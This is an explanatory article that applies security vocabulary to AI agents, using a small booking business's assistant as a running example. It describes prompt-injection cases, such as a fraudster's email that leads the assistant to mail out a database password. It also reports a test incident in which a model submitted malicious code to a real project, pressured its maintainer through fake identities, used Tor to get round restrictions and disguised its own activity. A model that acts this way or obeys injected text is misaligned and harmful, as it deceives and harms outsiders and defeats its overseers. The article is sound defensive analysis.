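# Threat, vulnerability, weakness, exploit and attack vector in the security analysis of AI agents

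## AI agents, untrusted input and the five security terms

Threat, weakness, vulnerability, exploit and attack vector are terms that security analysts use to describe how a computer system can come to harm. Security standards give each term its own meaning because studying who might rob a bank's website, repairing the site's code and blocking a suspicious message are different jobs. People outside the profession treat the terms as near-synonyms. The terms were developed for conventional software such as databases and web servers. Analysts now also apply them to AI agents, but some of the terms fit agents less well.

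### What an AI agent is and what it reads

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its outputs cause actions such as sending a message or running a command. Without tools, a language model only produces text, and a person usually has to act on that text before it has any effect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must also take in information from its surroundings, keep track of what has happened over several turns, and make and carry out plans. Filters on the input and output can cover a model that takes one input and gives one output, but Chu argues that an agent can cause harm through a series of individually authorised actions, and that text an attacker plants in its memory may take effect weeks later.

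An outsider's text can steer an agent by entering the model's context, the long stretch of text that the software around the model assembles as its input. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, such as an email or a web page. The model predicts what should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software turns some of those predictions into tool calls.

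Nothing in this process separates instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token. Developers can mark an email as data and train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. These measures make an attack harder, but David C argues that they still impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

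Untrusted input is any text or data the agent reads that someone outside the operator's control could have written. Most of it is harmless, but it is still untrusted because of who could have written it. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) similarly describes an untrusted system component as one that has an unknown or suspicious origin and that designers must treat as deliberately malicious.

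Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does what the attacker wants. In direct injection, the attacker enters the instructions themselves, for example by typing into a chat window. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in content the agent fetches or receives while working. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system, because the recruiter's software passes the line to the model.

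An attacker who succeeds can do whatever the agent can do. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent, compares prompt injection to code injection in an ordinary program, where the new instructions run with all the program's capabilities. An attacker can therefore send email through a model with access to a company's email account, whereas a model that can only write summaries will write a bad summary.

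### What there is to protect

Other terms describe what an attack damages. One is "asset". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, defines it only as anything of value in its handbook *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2015). Assets can include an organisation's image and reputation, according to the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

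Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody changes information, or the system that holds it, without permission. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it.

All of these depend on someone having decided who has permission to do what. A security policy is the set of rules that records those decisions. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act by which someone tries to get round a system's protections and violate its security policy. The same event can therefore be an attack under one policy and routine work under another. If an assistant emails a customer's record to an accountant, we can tell whether anything has gone wrong only by checking the policy.

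A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data or requests pass between parties with different permissions. *CWE-501*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, defines it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes to be trustworthy on the other. The flaw in this entry is mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message, after which programmers easily lose track of what they have checked. MITRE's example is the login code of a web application, but an agent's context also mixes trusted and untrusted data, by design.

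### An assistant for a small booking business

Van hamme and colleagues analyse one agent in detail, using a scenario that models a realistic deployment. They base the scenario on the documented features and default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A single developer runs an online booking platform for other businesses and has installed the assistant on a personal workstation. The developer uses the messaging service Telegram to tell it to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix to the test site. The assistant also reads and answers customers' support emails on the developer's behalf.

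It has these permissions:

- It can run commands on the workstation, and by that route it can read and change the live customer database.
- It can read, write and edit files in its workspace.
- It can browse the web.
- It can send messages by email and Telegram.
- It can search and retrieve what it has stored in long-term memory.

The assistant carries out these actions without asking the developer to confirm them. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what commands can access, but it is off by default.

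The scenario has seven assets.

| Asset | What it comprises |
| --- | --- |
| Credentials | Keys that give access to outside services |
| Messaging accounts | The email and Telegram accounts through which the assistant writes |
| Workspace files | Source code, deployment scripts, and a file holding the database password and further keys |
| History and memory | Past conversations and the assistant's long-term notes |
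| The assistant itself | The application and its settings |
| The database | Customers' personal details, bookings and invoices |
| The platform's users | People who receive messages that the assistant sends in the developer's name |

The web application, the program that processes payments and the reporting dashboard all use the same database as the assistant.

### The five terms in one familiar attack

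SQL injection is a good example for distinguishing the five terms because it is nearly thirty years old and involves no AI. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a visitor types a product name into an online shop's search box. The shop's program inserts the name into an SQL command, which the database runs to find matching products. If the program inserts the text unchanged, a visitor can type characters that have a special meaning in SQL and so change what the command does. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, an attacker may then read private data, alter or delete it, get past a password check, or in some cases run commands on the machine itself.

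| Term | Meaning | In the shop's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | A circumstance or event with the potential to cause harm through the system | Someone could copy the customer records out of the database |
| Weakness | A flaw or condition that could contribute to a vulnerability | The program builds SQL commands by pasting in text from outside |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in a particular system that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | This shop's search box works that way, any visitor can use it, and the database behind it holds customer records |
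| Exploit | A concrete input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability | A particular string that turns a product search into a request for every customer record |
| Attack vector | The route by which an attack reaches the system | The public search box |

Three related terms also apply here. The person who might steal the records is a threat source. The part of the string containing the request for the records is the payload, because it is meant to produce the effect the attacker wants. The attempt is an attack even if it fails.

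The entries in the table are separate because each can change while the others stay the same. If the same careless code were in an internal program that only ever searched for product names its programmer had typed in, the weakness would still be there, but no outsider could exploit it. In a 2008 episode that MITRE recounts, attackers altered a large number of web sites with one string that worked against many different programs, so a single exploit took advantage of a vulnerability in each program. The vector can vary too. The shop's program takes its text from a search box, while a program in another of MITRE's examples takes it from a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. If the shop repairs its code, the vulnerability disappears but the threat remains, because somebody may still want the customer records and try a stolen password next.

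Parameterised queries are a well-understood fix for SQL injection. The program sends the database the fixed command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as part of the command. SQL injection persists nonetheless, and MITRE ranked it second among the most dangerous software weaknesses of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek used "vulnerabilities" in its headline, but MITRE's title has "weaknesses".

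### The public lists, and where the standards part ways

Four public references turn up constantly in this kind of work.

- The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own record, so that, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains, professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue.
- The CWE list describes types of weakness that recur across many products, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) puts the number at 956 in the edition of October 2026.
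- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, expresses the severity of a vulnerability on a scale from 0 to 10, on which NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical" under the current version.
- NIST's risk guide sets out how an organisation can combine threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact into a judgement of risk, meaning how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do.

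These bodies do not fully agree on the terms. NIST allows a vulnerability to lie in an organisation's procedures, its management or its dependence on a supplier. The CVE definition, as NVD's *Vulnerabilities* quotes it, covers only flaws in the logic of software and hardware components. A support desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks therefore has a vulnerability under NIST's definition but not under CVE's. Sources also classify SQL injection differently. MITRE lists it as a weakness and remarks that the phrase is "attack-oriented", NIST refers in a footnote to "the threat of SQL injections", and David C calls it a class of vulnerability. Shirey complained in 2007 that writers frequently say "threat" when they mean "vulnerability".

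Using these terms loosely does little harm in conversation, but it can lead somebody to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the shop's owner finds the malicious string in the site's logs and records it as "the vulnerability". The natural response is to block that string, but MITRE calls the method of listing forbidden inputs "riddled with loopholes". The string is an exploit. The vulnerability is that the program pastes visitors' text into commands, and until that is fixed, the next attacker can word the input differently.

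David C warns that security staff who know web sites well tend to make a more serious version of this mistake. They treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection and look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. David C argues that current language models have none, and warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. David C recommends assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary, predictable code to limit what the agent can do afterwards. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

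Van hamme and colleagues liken prompt injection to code injection, and they give much the same advice, which is to prioritize restricting permissions and network access over filtering input. So the comparison is a problem only if it leads people to expect a complete fix for prompt injection.

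## Threat: what could cause harm, and how

Security writers mainly use "threat" to mean either something harmful that could happen or somebody who could make it happen. The choice of meaning affects whether accidents belong on a list of threats, and how to classify an agent that does damage when nobody has attacked it.

### Threats as events

NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, an individual or the country through an information system. The harm has to come through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service, which prevents legitimate users from using the system.

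A threat source is whatever causes such an event, which is called a threat event. NIST's list of sources includes hostile attacks, human errors, failures of hardware or software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures outside its control. A threat scenario is a set of threat events, ordered in time, that ends in harm.

NIST separates threat sources from threat events because different sources can cause the same event. In its example, a server could go offline because of an attacker who floods it with traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. An organisation that thinks only about attackers might buy traffic filters and still lose the server in a power cut.

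Scenarios are useful because some vulnerabilities become exploitable only after an attacker has exploited others. Suppose a fraudster sends an email with hidden instructions to the booking business's support address. The assistant reads it, opens the workspace file that holds the database password, and emails the password to the fraudster. The fraudster logs in to the database from another country and copies the customers' details. The last step works only if the database accepts logins from anywhere. A reviewer who looked only at the database might rate that flaw as minor, since an outsider would still need the password. NIST considers it more useful to analyse how threat events could exploit several vulnerabilities together than to analyse each one separately. It adds that the story in a scenario helps explain a risk to other people.

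Shirey makes similar distinctions in different terms. A threat is the potential for a security violation, which exists whenever an entity, circumstance, capability, action or event could cause harm. A threat action is an occurrence that realises the threat, by accident or on purpose. The threat agent is the entity that performs the action, or an event that leads to it. The threat consequence is the resulting security violation, of which Shirey recognises four basic types: unauthorised disclosure, deception, disruption and usurpation.

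| Term | Whose term | In the fraudster's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Both | Somebody could copy the customers' details out of the database |
| Threat source | NIST | The fraudster, who has the intent and a method |
| Threat event | NIST | Any one step, such as the assistant emailing the password |
| Threat scenario | NIST | The whole sequence, from the first email to the copied details |
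| Threat action | Shirey | A step that has actually happened |
| Threat agent | Shirey | The fraudster, and on a literal reading also the assistant, which sends the password |
| Threat consequence | Shirey | Unauthorised disclosure |

An analyst can list threat events before any of them has occurred, whereas Shirey's threat action is something that has taken place. Writers often use "threat" to mean a threat action, a misuse Shirey complains about. Someone who writes "we blocked forty threats" in a monthly report makes this mistake, because they are counting malicious emails that arrived. If the count falls to zero the next month, the threat may be just as large, because the senders may have moved to another route. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their timing, target, resources or method in response to a safeguard.

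Neither source sets a universal standard for using the word. NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, though other organisations may use it, and Shirey presents his glossary's recommendations as personal opinions.

### Threats as people

Shirey's glossary also includes a narrower definition, in which a threat is a hostile entity's ability to exploit a system combined with its demonstrated, presumed or inferred intent to do so. Shirey advises against using this definition in Internet documents unless they make clear that it comes from elsewhere.

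In *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report*, a post on his security blog TaoSecurity, Richard Bejtlich defines a threat as "a party with the capabilities and intentions to exploit a vulnerability in an asset". If an intruder uses a hole in Microsoft's web server software to take over a website, the intruder is the threat and the hole is the vulnerability. In another post, *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101*, he writes that "a threat is a party, an actor".

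This definition makes it hard to confuse a threat with a vulnerability, which has no intentions. It also helps in deciding who should do the work. Bejtlich describes a magazine article that was presented in its headline as a research plan on "threats". He expected to read about police, intelligence agencies and the military investigating criminals and foreign states, but the article discussed building safeguards into systems before delivery, which is a job for manufacturers.

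It also leads an analyst to questions that can often be answered. Shirey notes that an adversary is likely to attack only if they have a motive, a method and an opportunity. A fraudster who wants the booking business's customer records has all three, because the support address is public and writing an email takes little skill. A foreign intelligence service has far more skill but probably little interest in the bookings, so the developer can reasonably worry about the fraudster first.

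The actor definition mainly leaves out accidents. Of NIST's five ways to lose the server, only the traffic flood and the malicious administrator involve someone who intends harm. For the booking business, a mistaken database update could destroy the same records as an attack. An analyst who prefers the actor definition could list accidents separately under another name, but would have to remember to do so.

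The documents Bejtlich cites also use "threat" more broadly than he does. The passage he quotes from NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) lists floods, long power failures and unintentional data entry among the threats. The government report he praises for its proper use of the term defines a threat as a circumstance or event, and calls the people "threat agents". These documents support his main complaint, that threats and vulnerabilities are different things, but not his further claim that every threat is a party. A reader made a related objection in a comment on TaoSecurity, saying that lightning is a threat agent and that several threats arise from it, such as killing a person or disabling a server.

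For an AI agent, the event-based definition seems better. It covers accidents, and it still lets analysts name the actor, because they can call the fraudster a "threat source".

### Threats and vulnerabilities that have no counterpart

Shirey defines a "dangling threat" as a threat "for which there is no corresponding vulnerability and, therefore, no implied risk", and a "dangling vulnerability" as a vulnerability with no corresponding threat and, again, no implied risk. Shirey does not recommend either term for Internet documents, but the booking assistant can have one of each.

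As an example of a dangling threat, suppose a fraudster wants the assistant to pay a false invoice from the business's bank account, but the assistant has no access to the account and none of the keys on the workstation opens it. The assistant cannot make the payment, however persuasive the fraudster's emails are. NIST, without using Shirey's term, gives the similar example of an organisation that has no database system and so is not vulnerable to SQL injection.

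As an example of a dangling vulnerability, suppose the developer leaves a tablet at home with no passcode and with Telegram open. The assistant obeys messages from the developer's account without asking for confirmation, so anyone who picked up the tablet could order the assistant to send out the customer list. The flaw is exploitable, but the developer lives alone and has no visitors, so nobody is there to exploit it.

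How these cases are classified depends on the definition of "threat". Under the actor definition, the tablet is a dangling vulnerability until a particular person has both the ability and the intention to use it. Under NIST's definition, it is hardly a dangling vulnerability, because a burglary is an event that could cause harm whether or not any burglar is targeting the house.

The bank account example gives the opposite result. NIST's definition of a threat does not mention vulnerabilities, so the false invoice is still a threat even though the assistant cannot pay it. Bejtlich's definition, read strictly, requires a party able to exploit a vulnerability, and this fraudster has none to exploit. The 2002 NIST guide would also have excluded the case, because it defined a threat as the potential for a source to exercise "a specific vulnerability", as quoted by TaoSecurity. NIST withdrew that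 edition in September 2012.

"No implied risk" is a safer conclusion about the bank account than about the tablet, because the developer can check what the assistant is able to reach but can only guess who might enter the house. Setting a passcode takes little effort, so there is little reason to rely on that guess. The false invoice is also worth keeping on the list, because it becomes a risk once the developer connects the assistant to the bank.

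### The agent as target, means or origin

An attacker can target the assistant itself, for example by corrupting its long-term memory or by sending so many support emails that it stops answering real customers. In these cases the assistant is the asset, and the threat terms apply to it as they would to a web server.

An attacker can also use the assistant to reach somebody else. A fraudster's email might cause it to send the platform's users a false payment request in the developer's name. NIST's guide allows for this, since it covers threats directed through one organisation against another. But the terms for the cause of the harm no longer line up. NIST's threat source is the fraudster, who has the intent. Shirey's threat agent is the entity that performs the threat action, and it is the assistant that sends the message. An analyst who writes only "threat agent: the assistant" has left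 out the person who planned the fraud. (Whether prompt injection is itself a threat is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The definitions are hardest to apply when harm starts with the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recorded an example in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour.

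In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to read, which made the agent itself a source of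 untrusted input. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### Threat source or faulty component?

No outsider told Mythos 5 to do any of this. One response is to treat the agent as a threat source in its own right, much like a human intruder, and another is to treat it as a component that malfunctioned.

Under NIST's definition, these answers overlap. The agent is a threat source either way, because NIST lists software failure as a threat source, and the answers differ only on the type. Under Bejtlich's definition, the answers exclude each other, because a component that malfunctions has no intentions and so cannot be a threat. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act, so calling the episode an "attack" assumes it was intentional rather than a malfunction.

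The agent adapted to obstacles, which is a good reason to class it with human attackers. AISI reports that it used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. After the public challenge, it considered adopting a new identity and continuing. This looks a lot like threat shifting, which a failing hard disk does not do. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, with overreach and dishonesty, terms that people do not normally apply to broken equipment.

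Experiments at AISI provide further evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the malicious submission, with a simulator supplying every response so that nothing reached the real internet. During long tasks, an agent's software condenses earlier work into a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when they asked it directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16 additions, it still continued in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

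So a lack of information does not explain the behaviour well. Intention also does not require malice. A burglar who only wants money still intends to break in. Bejtlich's definition requires only the intention to exploit a vulnerability, and Mythos 5 arguably meets it, since its written reasoning included plans for disguising the malicious part of its code.

The case for a faulty component begins with the set-up. AISI says the agent was trying to complete the task it had been set. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. AISI had also left the internet open and had not specifically told the agent to avoid deceiving people. These mistakes only partly explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the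 task properly.

The model's reasoning was also defective. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a file of the kind that programmers write for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers have one. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed it to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they describe their evidence for that cause as relatively indirect. If they are right, the developer has a defect to find and repair, which is not the case when the threat is a criminal gang.

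Human error can contribute more than it did in AISI's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. NIST allows a threat scenario to have several sources, so an analyst can list both the misconfiguration and the model's behaviour as sources.

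NIST estimates likelihood differently for each type of threat source. The analyst considers an adversary's intent, capability and targeting, but relies on past records and other data for failures and accidents. Treating the agent as a faulty component therefore means looking for a failure rate. Järviniemi and colleagues provide some figures from 100 simulated security challenges, each run several times, in which they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

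| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The researchers cannot tell how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 comes from better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, and how much comes from recognising the test. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain for a related reason, since in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. Unlike a disk, an agent may fail at a different rate when it is being measured, which considerably weakens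 the failure-rate approach.

The rates also come from security challenges run with the usual filters off, so they are weak evidence of how often an assistant answering support emails would do something similar. AISI reports no clear indication of such behaviour outside testing.

The booking platform's developer does not have to decide whether an agent can have intentions. Shirey sorts a system's components by how much the rest of the system must trust them. A "benign" component holds sensitive permissions, and designers assume that any violation it commits will be accidental and unlikely to affect overall security. The developer treats the assistant roughly this way now. After July 2026, Shirey's "untrusted" category looks safer for an agent with broad permissions, because it lets designers plan for malice without having to show that the agent is malicious. AISI reached a similar view about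 its own tests, and now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit and to limit in advance what it could do. Even if designers treat the agent as untrusted, its developer can still investigate the same behaviour as a defect in the model.

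## Weakness: a flaw that may not be exploitable

An attack depends on some flaw, which security analysts often call a weakness. They use the word in three ways, which differ on whether an exploitable flaw still counts as a weakness.

### Three meanings of the word

In MITRE's CWE list, a weakness is a type of mistake that recurs across many products. One entry covers hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys that a programmer writes into the program, where administrators cannot change them. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, developers with very different habits can introduce the same type of mistake.

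The software company Red Hat calls a missing safeguard a "weakness" if it makes a threat more likely or more frequent but does not meet the company's exploitability criteria for a vulnerability.

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, which makes weakness the broader category.

The booking business has a workspace file that contains the database password in plain text. Analysts may label this flaw differently depending on the definitions they use.

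| Meaning | If nobody can exploit the flaw | If somebody can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE: a type of mistake found across products | One instance of a weakness | Still an instance of that weakness, which now contributes to a vulnerability |
| Red Hat: a missing safeguard that fails the exploitability test | A weakness | A vulnerability instead |
| NIST: the broader category | A weakness | A weakness and a vulnerability |

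Red Hat uses "weakness" for a flaw that is not known to be exploitable, while NIST uses it for a flaw whether or not it is known to be exploitable. "Unexploitable weakness" is clearer when nobody can exploit the flaw in the system being analyzed.

### The 2022 debate

These differences came up in May 2022 on the mailing list of the board for CWE and CAPEC, MITRE's companion catalogue of attack patterns. Alec Summers of MITRE told the board that a working group had struggled to agree on good definitions, and later noted that the CWE and CAPEC sites defined "weakness" differently. He circulated the group's draft, which defined a weakness as "a type of mistake" in design, implementation or another phase of a product's life that could, under the right conditions, contribute to vulnerabilities in products from different vendors.

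Jeremy West of Red Hat replied with his company's definition. He added that Red Hat had also defined "vulnerability" broadly enough to include weaknesses, because its staff kept disagreeing when they treated the two as separate. These definitions are hard to reconcile, since a weakness is not a vulnerability under one and always is under the other. Another member, Kurt Seifried, asked whether Red Hat's definition of "weakness" covered business processes such as a password reset policy. West said it covered only running programs.

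Alexander Hoole proposed putting the terms in order:

- A bug is an instance of a flaw in a system's design, implementation or operation.
- A weakness is a bug that could lead to a vulnerability.
- A vulnerability is a property of the system that someone can exploit, by accident or on purpose.
- An exploit succeeds in causing a security failure through one or more vulnerabilities.

Hoole applied the terms to Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in the logging software Log4j, and traced it to two underlying weaknesses. His order makes it easy to see that one vulnerability can have several causes. But he explained the difference between "could" and "can" as one of probability, which seems wrong for many unexploitable weaknesses. If no outsider's text ever reaches a piece of carelessly written code, an attacker can't exploit it because they lack access, not because the odds are low. His order also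 requires every weakness to be a bug, which causes problems with language models.

Summers objected later that summer that West's definition emphasized missing safeguards too much and mistakes too little. He wrote that the absence of a mitigation does not always warrant a new weakness type. This objection is fairly narrow, and CWE does list some missing safeguards. One entry, "Missing Authorization", covers programs that never check whether a user may do what they ask. In October 2026 MITRE named another entry "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action", which seems to fit the booking assistant, since it acts without asking the developer to confirm. Summers still has a point, because every system lacks countless safeguards. An analyst needs a reason to expect a particular safeguard before counting its absence as a flaw.

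MITRE's *CWE Glossary* currently defines a weakness as "a condition" in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. The definition does not mention mistakes or safeguards. However, MITRE has not used the word "weakness" consistently. Its introduction for newcomers gives the same definition but then explains that the name of each entry includes "the mistake (i.e., weakness)". A condition can exist without anyone having made a mistake, so the choice between "condition" and "mistake" affects whether some properties of AI models count as weaknesses.

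### Chains and composites

An attack often depends on several weaknesses. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions that make another exploitable. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* gives an example that begins with an integer overflow, where the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has to store it. If the program was calculating how much memory to reserve, it may reserve too little and then write past the end of that memory, which is a buffer overflow. MITRE calls the integer overflow "primary" and the buffer overflow "resultant".

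There are recorded chains in AI products too. One case in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for the weakness most closely associated with prompt injection, concerns a library that uses a language model to write database queries. The library also ran Python code to visualize the results, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run code of their choosing instead. In another case, prompt injection let an attacker force a service to fetch data from any web address.

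MITRE notes that one automated code scanner might flag the primary weakness in a chain and another the resultant one, and that both would be correct. Similarly, one reviewer of the query library might report the prompt injection and another the unrestricted Python code. The library's developers can stop this attack by addressing either, but the Python code is the better place to start because restricting what generated code can do is ordinary software work, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection in current models.

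In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. One example is symbolic link following on UNIX systems, where an attacker plants a link so that a program opens a different file from the one intended. The attack requires a predictable file name, permissions that are too loose, and a chance to act between two steps of the program. A developer can prevent the attack by removing any one of these.

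The booking assistant's password leak works in a similar way. It needs three conditions:

- The model may follow instructions in a customer's email.
- The assistant can read the file that holds the database password.
- The assistant can send text to an outsider without the developer's approval.

MITRE does not list this combination, and none of the four composites in its catalogue is specific to AI. The developer cannot reliably remove the first condition. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would not remove the last condition, because the assistant could still send the password out by browsing the web or running commands. The easiest fix is probably to move the password somewhere the assistant cannot read it.

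### Before and after the assistant can send email

A weakness can become exploitable even if nobody changes the flawed part. Suppose the developer had started with a more limited assistant that could read the support inbox and the workspace files and show plain-text summaries on the developer's screen. It could not send messages, browse the web or run commands.

A fraudster sends the support address an email with hidden instructions to reveal the database password. The model follows them and puts the password in its summary. Only the developer, who already has the password, sees the summary, so the fraudster can't exploit the weaknesses to steal the password.

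They are still exploitable for other purposes. The same fraudster could make the summary leave out a complaint or include a false statement, which harms integrity rather than confidentiality. Anyone who records a weakness as unexploitable should therefore state which harm they mean.

The developer then adds a tool for sending email, so that the assistant can answer customers.

| Condition | Before the email tool | After the email tool |
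| --- | --- | --- |
| The model may follow instructions in a customer's email | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant can read the database password | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant can send text to an outsider | No | Yes |
| A fraudster's email can steal the password | No | Yes |

The email tool may have no flaw of its own. It sends each message to the address it is given, as it should, so the developer would find nothing wrong by reviewing the tool alone. The developer therefore has to review the whole assistant again.

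David C recommends a simple rule to address this problem, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who writes to the support address has no right to read the workspace files, so the assistant should lose access to them while it handles the stranger's email. It could still write a reply, but a hijacked reply could reveal much less.

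Changing an agent's model, like adding a tool, can make an existing weakness exploitable. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre collects vulnerability records, has an example from November 2026 involving Kiro Web, an Amazon product that gives subscribers a hosted development environment with AI agents. Kiro Web did not properly sanitise content that mixed data with markup. According to the record, an outsider might have been able to run commands in a subscriber's environment when the agent was running specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon has since fixed the problem. A developer who switches an agent to a cheaper model could introduce this kind of risk without changing any code.

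It helps to write down why a weakness is unexploitable. A developer who later reads "the assistant has no way to send data out", rather than just "not exploitable", will know to reassess the weakness if that changes.

NIST's term "predisposing condition" covers some of these reasons. It means a circumstance that raises or lowers the likelihood that a threat event, once it has begun, will lead to harm. A building's location in a flood-prone area raises that likelihood, and a computer's lack of a network connection lowers it. Neither is a flaw in the way that careless code is. The limited assistant's lack of any route out was a predisposing condition that lowered the likelihood of theft. It kept the password safe, but an analyst who listed only weaknesses would have left it out.

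### A model with no boundary between instructions and data

A language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It is hard to decide whether this is a mistake, a condition or simply how the model works, and the wording of CWE-1427 partly supports each answer.

The full name of the entry is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralization means ensuring that input has certain security properties before a program uses it. According to MITRE, the weakness exists when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse users' input with the developer's directives. This definition places the fault in how the product constructs its prompts. But MITRE also writes that language models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, and that a model often cannot distinguish the malicious ones. If so, constructing prompts more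 carefully can only partly fix the weakness.

Some products have a clear mistake that can be completely repaired. The January 2026 edition of the entry describes an application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but the program accepts any text, so a user can add instructions. The programmer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

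The booking assistant cannot use this repair, because a genuine customer's email may contain any sentence. MITRE rates sanitising the input as highly effective and separating users' text from the developer's as moderately effective. The high rating makes sense for entry numbers, but it looks too optimistic for emails. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways.

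MITRE also classifies CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements, such as the characters that separate the parts of a command. SQL has a known set of these elements, but English has no fixed set of words that turn a sentence into an instruction.

The National Cyber Security Centre's argument differs most from MITRE's classification on this point. David C suggests that developers stop treating prompt injection as code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that they cannot fully repair a language model in this way.

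SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. David C warns that something similar could happen now that companies are adding language models to most kinds of application. David C says only that a full fix may never come, and a model that really processed instructions and data separately would undermine the argument.

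### Mistake, condition or normal operation

The missing boundary is difficult to call a mistake by the developers of language models, since a mistake implies that they could have done better, and nobody has shown them how to build a complete boundary. They can still do better or worse at building a partial one. MITRE lists training that does not account for malicious inputs as one way the weakness can arise, and the Kiro Web record suggests that some models are easier to exploit than others.

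The MITRE glossary reserves "insufficient" for properties that vary on a continuous scale, and gives the example of randomness, which matters far more for a cryptographic key than for choosing a greeting. Resistance to injected instructions probably also varies this way. A model's resistance could be insufficient for an agent with access to a customer database but sufficient for one that only suggests film titles.

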